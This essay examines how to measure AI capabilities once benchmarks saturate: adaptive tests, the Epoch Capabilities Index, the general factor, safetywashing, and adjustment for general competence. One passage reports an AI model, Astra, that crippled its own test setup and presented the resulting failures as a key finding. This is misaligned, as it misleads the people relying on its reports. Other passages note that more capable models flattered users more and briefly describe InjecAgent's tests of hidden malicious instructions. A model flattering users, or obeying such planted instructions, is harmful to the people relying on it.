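Suppose the hidden scores in four successive years are 70, 85, 100 and 115, but the test stops at 100. The recorded scores are 70, 85, 100 and 100. An ordinary straight line fitted to them rises by 10.5 points a year, although the hidden scores rise by 15. A Tobit model allows for the last hidden score being above 100, so its estimate can be much closer to 15.

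Ignoring the ceiling can lead to much larger errors. *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022) compared several methods in 30 simulated settings. The ordinary methods had average squared errors at least nearly double those of the methods that accounted for the limit. The ordinary methods' errors also grew as more of the data reached the limit, while those of the Tobit models, which account for it, stayed largely stable.

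In a simulation, however, the researchers choose how the hidden scores behave. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) points out that Tobit models need strong assumptions about the distribution of those scores, and nobody knows the right assumptions for a set of AI models. Benchmark scores also rarely reach a hard limit. In the 40-item example, the expected score never quite reaches 100%, and much of the compression happens between 82% and 99%, where a Tobit model would assume that every score equals the hidden score. When several AI models get full marks, the method cannot rank them by their scores alone. It is more useful for estimating an average trend in which a few AI models reach the limit than for judging whether the newest one has crossed a threshold.

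### Harder items and adaptive tests

New measurements are better than corrections to old ones, but adding more items of the same difficulty helps little. Measuring a model at ability 3 as precisely as the original 40 items measure a model at ability 0 would take about 920 items of difficulty 0, but only 40 of difficulty 3. A test made up only of difficulty 3 items would be useless for older models, because a model at ability 0 would get only about 1% of them right. Splitting the 40 items evenly between difficulty 0 and difficulty 3 keeps the standard error below 0.4 at every ability from 0 to 3, so one test can be used for the whole trend.

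An adaptive test instead gives each test-taker different items, based on their performance so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each item in six benchmarks. When a new model takes the test, a program estimates its ability from its answers so far, picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability level, and repeats until it reaches the item limit.

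Hofmann and colleagues tried adaptive testing on versions of six models saved at successive points in training. A model should generally improve as it trains, so its measured ability should rise from one version to the next. They measured how consistently it did, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a rise at every step. With 10 items per benchmark, the correlation was 0.76 for adaptive testing and 0.48 for a competing method. With 50 items, it was 0.86 for adaptive testing and 0.62 for the competing method. The adaptive results also better predicted how models would rank on a different benchmark of the same ability.

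Adaptive testing also gives some protection against wrong answer keys. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had incorrect labels, and the program tends to avoid such items because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, *a*. An item with a discrimination of 0.5 can provide at most a ninth of the information that an item with a discrimination of 1.5 can.

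However, the method can only choose among the items it has. If every item has difficulty 0, no order of questions will measure a model at ability 3 well. The experiment also used partly trained models of modest ability, so it is good evidence that adaptive tests use existing items efficiently, but not that they can measure the strongest models well. Estimating a new item's difficulty requires some models that can solve it, and specialists need time to write difficult biology or cybersecurity tasks and check the answers. They may have to write new tasks often, since benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI.

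### Linking many tests on one scale

Another approach is to accept that each test will be useful only briefly, and to link old tests to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It uses the two-parameter formula, but treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. This method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

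Models that have taken more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose models A and B take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130, B and C take a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, which puts its ability at 130. B scores 88%, which puts its ability at 150. B scores only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be about 160. C scores 62% on the hard benchmark, which puts its ability at 165. The formula predicts that C would score 97% on the easy benchmark. The gap between B and C is 35 percentage points on the hard benchmark but would be only 9 on the easy one.

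Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer has to estimate them together with the models' abilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores. The scores alone do not fix the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so that no model's place on the scale depends entirely on tests that were much too hard or too easy for it.

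A benchmark's slope matters as much as its difficulty when interpreting a trend. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same estimated difficulty. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If ability grew steadily, ARC-AGI scores would rise quickly and then level off while WeirdML scores were still climbing.

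Ho and colleagues estimated that the ability of leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They could track this rise over years in which individual benchmarks came into use and fell out of it. They also compared their estimates with METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, which suggests that the scale reflects more than the peculiarities of the benchmarks used to build it.

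Linking benchmarks into a combined scale still requires hard tests, because the scale cannot separate the best models if no benchmark does. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

### One number for many abilities

The linked scale assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Their formula underestimates some Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and overestimates several on GeoBench, which uses images.

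This is a serious problem for anyone assessing a particular danger, because a model could gain ten ECI points through better mathematics and programming while its ability to help with a biological weapon stayed the same. It could also become much better at that one task without its ECI changing much.

The single number predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average, for reasons discussed in the next section. But the average fit can be good even when a dangerous ability departs from the pattern, particularly if few of the benchmarks test that ability.

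Epoch AI addresses this more directly by estimating ability separately for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity version adds 34 benchmarks because the general index contains almost no tests of hacking. It can reveal an unusual jump in one model's cybersecurity ability, or show that one company's models have started to do better in cybersecurity than expected from their general ability.

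The method cannot show whether cybersecurity as a whole is advancing faster than other abilities, because it scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using the results for long-term comparisons between domains. Evaluators could avoid this problem by linking only tests of the ability they are worried about, on a separate scale. They would need many models to take overlapping sets of those tests, which is difficult when each company runs its own private tests.

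### Whether the units are equal

Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, on which a gain of one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the ECI is not such a scale, because the size of its units depends on the choice of S-shaped curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is worth one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% is worth three. Other curves would give different gaps, and the data hardly favour one over another. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about as well as the logistic curve.

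How fast AI seems to be improving depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues convert a steady gain of 0.55 units a year into a time horizon that becomes 7.6 times as long each year. Progress by the same models looks steady on one chart and exponential on the other, and Lewis sees no good way to decide which chart shows the true shape of progress.

Changes in the benchmarks can also look like changes in the models. Ho and colleagues found that the speed of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024, shortly before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. Those from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the earlier ones, and Lewis suspects that the index came to favour what the new models did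 best. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since it is also consistent with a real acceleration. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI holds that the scale is linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis disputes the assumption of linearity, and Epoch AI states it without defending it. A better reply to Lewis is that many uses of the scale need only the order of the models, which Lewis agrees mostly holds. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order.

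A company can use the order of models on a scale to check whether its new model is ahead of an older one that already needed strong safeguards. But to forecast when its models will cross a capability threshold, it needs either equal units on that scale or evidence of how the scale relates to the harmful task.

The objection also applies to the 40-item example. Growth there is steady only in that the odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor every year, and someone who prefers another scale could call it fast or slow. They would still have to agree that the model at ability 3 is better than the model at ability 2, and that the two models' scores barely differ.

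### Learning from how models solve easy items

A score records only whether a model solved an item, while the transcript also records how, including the model's reasoning and tool use. When two pupils solve the same easy chess puzzle, a teacher may still be able to tell who is stronger by listening to them explain their moves. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether something similar works for AI models.

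The researchers simulated saturation using past models and test items in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. They counted an item as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it, and used the remaining, harder items to measure the true ability of 16 newer models. They then tried to predict that ability using only transcripts in which the new models had solved saturated items.

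The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges which one shows more ability. The researchers converted these judgments into estimates of ability by including older models of known ability in the comparisons. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. On the ability scale itself, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an average squared error of 1.01, and predicting from simple features such as length gave 0.86, but neither was reliably better than the baseline.

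The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model had the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. Still, the results are encouraging in programming, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvement was statistically significant only in these two domains.

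Judging a model without its full transcript can be much less accurate. In cybersecurity, removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing their tool use raised it to 0.79. Companies often hide their commercial models' reasoning, so outsiders would have to judge without it. Doing so still beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested, but the researchers tried this only on programming.

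The method was also less reliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-year tests. Its worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. The judges, calibrated on older models, badly underestimated a sharp rise in mathematical ability, placing the new models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges lowered the error only to 3.37.

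## The general factor: why most benchmarks rise together

The Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise a model's capabilities in one number because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, lay behind them. Psychologists have argued about *g* ever since. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical finding that a single number summarises people's test scores well, typically accounting for 40% to 60% of the variation, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes the correlations.

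The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in AI models' scores across many benchmarks. Many people interpret it as a measure of general competence. Evaluators need to know whether that interpretation is right, because scores on a hazardous biology test may rise along with scores on algebra and common-sense tests, and what that rise means depends on its cause.

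### Components and factors in three benchmarks

Suppose a large group of models took benchmarks in mathematics, programming and biology, and their scores had these invented correlations:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Programming | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Biology | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The best weights here are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.58 for programming and 0.55 for biology. The resulting sum, called the first component, has a variance of 2.28, or 76% of the total. The second component accounts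 for as much of the remaining variance as possible, which is 15% of the total, and the third accounts for the last 9%. If the three benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for about 33%.

In its simplest version, factor analysis assumes that each score is the sum of a shared factor, multiplied by a number called a loading, and a part specific to that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for biology reproduce the table exactly (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The square of each loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. The rest comes from features specific to each benchmark, such as an odd answer format or errors in the answer key. As Kearns points out, principal component analysis implicitly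 treats all the variation as shared, which is why it gives 76% instead of 65%.

Some researchers report a third kind of percentage, a factor's share of the *common* variance. In this example it would be 100%, because there is only one factor. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they may be of different kinds, and because each study used different models and benchmarks.

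A first component summarizes one set of scores, so it depends on which benchmarks the analyst included. Adding nine more mathematics tests to the three benchmarks above would make it close to a mathematics score. A large first component also doesn't require a general ability, an objection the psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised to Spearman in 1916. Suppose recall, arithmetic and planning are unrelated skills. The mathematics benchmark draws equally on arithmetic and planning, the programming benchmark on planning and recall, and the biology benchmark on recall and arithmetic. Any two benchmarks share one of their two skills, so every correlation is 0.50 and the first component accounts for 67% of the variance, even though no skill affects all three benchmarks.

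### Safety benchmarks and the sign of a correlation

A company that trains a larger model and reports a higher score on a "safety" benchmark may be presenting ordinary progress as progress in safety. To find out how many benchmarks allow this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. Across 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, the first principal component accounted for 78% of the variance in scores among the base models and 71% among the chat models. They used each model's value on this component as its capabilities score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results of each safety benchmark.

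Some of the results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations more often | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions more often | 81% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists more attempts to get round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −67% |
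| WMDP, chemical security | Knows less that is hazardous | −81% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knows less that is hazardous | −86% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that is hazardous | −87.5% |

For comparison, among chat models the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA are at least as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues warn here of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

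The negative signs are easy to misread because Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher one always meant a safer model. The −67% for sycophancy means that more capable chat models flattered users more. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge, and its usual score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Reversing that score changes only the sign of a rank correlation, so accuracy on the biosecurity questions had a correlation of +87.5% with general capability, which means that more capable models knew more about biological weapons.

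Ren and colleagues judge WMDP to be fairly safe from being used for misleading publicity, because its score is reversed and gets worse as a model becomes more capable. That is correct for their purpose, but for somebody tracking danger, the strength of the correlation matters more than its sign, and hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability about as closely as ETHICS scores did. If a new model answers more WMDP questions correctly, it knows more that an attacker could use, but the improvement may be no more than its general score would have predicted, in which case it is weak evidence of special progress in biology.

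How closely a test follows general capability can depend on the scoring rule alone. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its success), RMS calibration error and the Brier score. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. The Brier score also penalises uncertainty. In a simple yes-or-no version, the first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. Across chat models answering the same general-knowledge questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. An evaluator could therefore report a large improvement in calibration or hardly any, depending on the measure they chose.

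### What Epoch AI found in newer benchmarks

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and several of its benchmarks are now too easy for leading models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on this component, and the weights were fairly similar. The listed weights range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

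Epoch AI's figure of half is lower than the 71% to 78% that Ren and colleagues found, but this is poor evidence that the general factor has weakened. Epoch AI used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of computer use and vision. Many models also lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which could also have changed the result.

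Epoch AI tested which components were real by comparing them with the components of random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline. The second gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This suggests that a company's priorities can affect its models in ways the general factor doesn't capture, although a borderline result from incomplete data is only weak support.

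In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The analysis later reverses these two medians, probably by mistake.) Campbell and Fiske would expect tests of the same ability to correlate more strongly than tests of different abilities, and here they do, but only by 0.11. Two mathematics benchmarks correlate only slightly more with each other than with a coding benchmark, so it is hard to show from correlations alone that they measure mathematics in particular.

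### One ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and everything else improves with it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in improving all of them at once.

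The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Developers now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if a single ability determined performance on every task. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness, but notes that such training might still generalise very well.

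We would expect roughly the same benchmark scores in both worlds, so more of the usual correlations won't show which one we are in. Epoch AI suggests giving models a test that resembles nothing in their training. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tests qualify. A developer could do better because it knows its own training data and could withhold a whole type of task from one version of a model.

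In a deep world, a company that trains a model only to write better software should expect the model's skill at hazardous biology to rise too. In a contingent world, that skill would rise only if the company trained for it or for something that draws on it, so leaving the relevant material out of training would be a much more promising safeguard. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. A company that doesn't know where should still test for abilities it never tried to improve, because if it wrongly assumes a contingent world, it could miss a dangerous ability.

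### Size as a common cause

Scores could also rise together because they share a cause outside the abilities themselves, and the obvious candidate is scale. Among base models, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96.5% between the capabilities score and training compute.

Ordinary factor models explain scores using only hidden abilities and errors, and earlier studies of this kind had found a dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac, for example, analysed 591 models and found that one factor, which they called artificial general ability, accounted for 66% of the variance. Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflected model size, and developed the structured capabilities model to separate size from ability. It makes each ability depend on the logarithm of an AI model's parameter count (the number of learned values it contains), but lets models of the same size differ. It also connects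 abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve like those in item response theory, instead of the straight line used in ordinary factor models.

Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between pairs of sets was 0.64. Subtracting the score predicted from model size alone lowered the average to 0.48 and made a few of the correlations slightly negative. In an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, whereas in a structured model the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

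Kearns concludes that the dominant factor appeared only because of size. The comparison is weak support for this, because the structured model added both an S-shaped curve and size. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its two largest factors had 41% and 37% of the common variance, almost the same split as with size included. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference to the split. Size did improve the model by two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity. In a separate test, the structured model predicted results on unseen puzzles with a smaller average error than a rival method, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

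The drop in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size. It suggests that size contributes to the correlations but that three quarters of the average remains without it. Some of that remainder may still be due to scale, because parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Models with the same parameter count may have learned from very different amounts of text, and parameter count alone explained only 12% to 52% of the variation in scores on these puzzles.

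Even a perfect measure of scale would not rule out either the deep or the contingent explanation. A larger model may do better at everything because size raises one general ability, or because it raises many separate abilities at once. Kearns makes no causal claim, and observing finished models would not be enough to justify one. Researchers would have to intervene, for example by training models of the same size on different material and checking which scores rise and fall together.

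### Why pooling models from different years inflates correlations

A model's release date produces correlations between benchmarks in much the same way as its size. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because older children have bigger feet and know more words. The correlation nearly disappears among children of the same age.

Benchmarks can behave the same way. Suppose three models from 2022 score 10, 20 and 30 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 in biology. Models that score higher in one subject score lower in the other, so the correlation is −1. Three models from 2026 score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 90, 80 and 70 in biology, again a correlation of −1. Across all six models, however, the correlation is +0.86. The pooled figure reflects four years of progress in both subjects and hides the trade-off within each year.

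Real benchmarks differ greatly in the range of release dates of the models they cover. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

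Krakauer measured the effect of release date using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. Date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71. So the models in this group that did unusually well for their date on one benchmark tended to do unusually well on the others. Model size could still explain part of this, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

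Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released in the year to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. Saturation could also produce a decline, because scores bunched near the top of a benchmark have little variation left to share.

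Whether to remove the time trend depends on the question. To predict whether next year's models will know more about pathogens, an evaluator can reasonably use the pooled trend, so long as the conditions behind it continue. To find out whether a pathogen test measures anything beyond general competence, an evaluator should compare models released at about the same time.

### Two models with the same general score

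The general factor is least useful for distinguishing models that score about the same on it, as the newest models from rival companies often do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but despite its higher general score, it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

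Epoch AI has also compared models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average, which fits their similar index scores. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set such a tight limit on the models it was testing that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

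*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that none met the employee standard, including the two that topped the index. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work in a particular job.

Even when the general factor is strong, two models with the same general score can differ widely on a single test. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, and its scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across a wide range of models. General ability accounts for 81% of the variance (0.90 squared). The other 19% leaves a standard deviation of about 11 points among models of equal general ability. If these differences follow a bell curve, two such models will be at least 15 points apart about a third of the time. A correlation of 0.90 is realistic, since it is the median Epoch AI found between its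 index and the benchmarks in it.

Some of these differences would be due to chance, especially on a test with as few tasks as Epoch AI's. Others could come from abilities the index barely measures, since a factor extracted from a set of benchmarks can reflect only what their tasks require. For example, models could differ widely in their judgment on open-ended work without much effect on their index scores.

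The same could happen with a dangerous ability. If a company finds a correlation of 0.90 between its biology test and a general index, the two scores have moved together across the models it compared, but they may not measure the same ability. The correlation could be just as high if developers had trained for both, or if larger and later models had gained two separate abilities at once. The company would still have to give its next model the biology test, because that model could match a rival's general score and still differ greatly from it in knowledge of pathogens.

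## Adjusting for general competence: what subtraction can and cannot show

If general competence raises nearly every score, evaluators can try to subtract it and look at what remains. They can remove one influence, task fluency, by simple counting. Removing the rest requires statistics, and the result depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the scores alone.

### Completion times effect

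An evaluator can usually see whether an answer completes the task, so in the earlier propaganda example we could write the average effect of a request as *p* × *e*, where *p* is the share of usable answers and *e* is the effect of each one. Suppose three successive models write articles to change readers' opinions, and a completed article from any of them shifts those opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale.

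| | Articles completed | Effect of a completed article | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 40% | 8 | 3.2 |
| Middle model | 95% | 8 | 7.6 |
| Newest model | 100% | 8 | 8.0 |

The average effect more than doubles and then levels off, even though persuasive skill does not change. Someone who saw only the last column might think that this skill had grown quickly and then reached a limit.

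The same averages could also result from a real gain in skill. If the oldest model had completed 80% of its articles, and each had moved readers by 4 points, its average would still be 3.2, but skill would have doubled by the middle model. Evaluators need every model's completion rate as well as its average to tell these two explanations apart. Once completion reaches 100%, any further rise must come from skill. If a fourth model averages 10 points, its completed articles must move readers by at least 10 points on average.

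When both factors change, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Suppose completion rises from 40% to 95% while the effect of a completed article rises from 8 to 10 points. The average rises by 6.3 points, from 3.2 to 9.5. The higher completion rate alone would have added 4.4 points, and better skill alone would have added 0.8. The other 1.1 points depend on both improving, which is another reason to report the two factors separately.

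*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of calculation to models built for particular countries. In one part of the test, the model should notice a cultural mistake in an ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. The share of relevant replies ranged from 25% to 100% across 27 models, yet the models' ranking was almost the same whether or not irrelevant replies counted against them (rank correlation 0.998). Most of these models rarely noticed the mistake even when their replies were relevant, so irrelevant replies were not the main reason they scored poorly.

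Completion mattered a great deal in another part of the test, where Choi and colleagues gave the models disguised requests for harmful help. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave such help only 8% of the time, but only 29% of its replies were proper refusals. The other 63% were irrelevant or incoherent. A successor that understood more of the requests could give harmful help more often even if it refused the same share of the requests it understood.

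Looking only at completed answers can also mislead, because a weak model may complete mostly the easy tasks. Suppose a good article moves readers by 12 points on easy topics, which make up half of the total, and by 4 points on hard ones. An older model completes 80% of its articles on the easy topics and none on the hard ones, so its completed articles have an average effect of 12. A newer model completes everything and averages 8. The newer model seems less skilled, although its articles on the easy topics work just as well. Comparing the models on topics that both completed avoids this mistake.

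Evaluators can also calculate how much the missing answers could change a score. InjecAgent tests whether a model that uses tools obeys malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. In Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent tasks and resisted the instructions in 32% of those. Its score on all 300 tasks would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a failure and 74% if every one counted as a success. OpenAI's o3-mini gave valid output every time, so its 87% score had no such range.

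### Residuals, partial correlations and bifactor models

Evaluators can't sort answers by general competence as they can by completion, so they estimate its contribution from other tests. The simplest method is regression. Suppose a regression across many models predicts a biology test score of 40 for a model at 140 on a general index, plus 1.5 points for every further point on the index. It then predicts 55 for a model at 150. If that model scores 62, its residual is +7, meaning it did 7 points better in biology than its general competence predicts.

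Residuals from such a line are uncorrelated with the general index, but they still correlate with the raw biology scores. If the biology test correlates 0.90 with the index, the residuals correlate 0.44 with the raw scores. If the test correlates only 0.50 with the index, the residuals correlate 0.87 with the raw scores, and the adjusted ranking of models will look much like the original one. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* discusses this problem in dementia research, where the residual approach identifies people who think more clearly than the damage to their brains would predict.

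A partial correlation is the correlation between two sets of residuals. It shows whether two tests still agree once both have lost what a third measure predicts. For tests *x* and *y* and a general index *z*, it is:

*r*(*xy*, adjusted for *z*) = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)]

Suppose a biology quiz and a coaching test correlate 0.80 with each other, and each correlates 0.85 with the index. The partial correlation is 0.28. Its square is about 0.08, so the quiz explains about 8% of the variation in coaching scores that the index leaves unexplained.

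A bifactor model does something similar for the individual items of several tests at once. Each item depends on a general factor shared by all items and a specific factor shared only by the items in its group. If a biology item has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on the biology factor, general competence accounts for 64% of its variance and biology for 16%. The other 20% is particular to the item or due to chance.

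These percentages are simple to calculate only because the model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026), which describes a bifactor model for AI benchmarks, calls this assumption unlikely for human abilities and says that nobody had yet tested the structure on the abilities of AI models. If skill at biology grows with general competence, the model attributes the shared growth to the general factor and only the remainder to the biology factor.

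The general factor can also be hard to interpret. *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* found that the general factor in studies of mental illness usually reflected one particular kind of problem rather than mental illness in general. It recommends choosing a reference domain in advance and defining the general factor by it. An evaluator could use tests of academic knowledge as the reference domain. The biology factor would then have a narrower but much clearer meaning, namely skill at biology beyond what academic knowledge predicts.

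A very strong general factor may leave too little variation to support separate factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted its benchmarks well and expected any further factors to correlate at nearly 1, which can keep the estimation from reaching a stable answer. It still found some links between residuals. After allowing for the general factor, models that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions.

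### Confounder, mediator or part of the ability

How to interpret an adjusted figure depends on why general competence and the dangerous ability are correlated. Suppose a company gives some of its models extra training on scientific papers, then measures how well all its models coach novices through laboratory work. The models with extra training score 20 points higher on average, but among models with the same score on the general index, the gap is 5 points. At least three explanations fit these figures.

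The company may have chosen its most competent models for the extra training. In that case, general competence is a confounder, a common cause of both the training and coaching, and a causal diagram would show an arrow from it to each. The chosen models would have been better coaches even without the training, so the adjusted figure of 5 points is the right estimate of the training's effect.

But perhaps the company chose the models at random, and training them on scientific papers made them more competent at everything, including coaching. In this diagram, training affects coaching both directly and through general competence, which is now a mediator. The training added 20 points, 15 of them through general competence. The company should use the full 20 when it decides how closely to guard the models, because novices benefit from better coaching whatever the cause. Researchers have studied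 the effect of model size on persuasion in this way, with task completion as the mediator. The next section covers their findings.

General competence may also be part of coaching itself. A good coach has to understand a vague question, plan the next step and explain it, and a general index measures much the same skills. An arrow between general competence and coaching would then be misleading, because a part does not cause the whole. Subtracting general competence leaves a narrower ability, perhaps knowledge of laboratory technique, and the 5 points measure only that ability.

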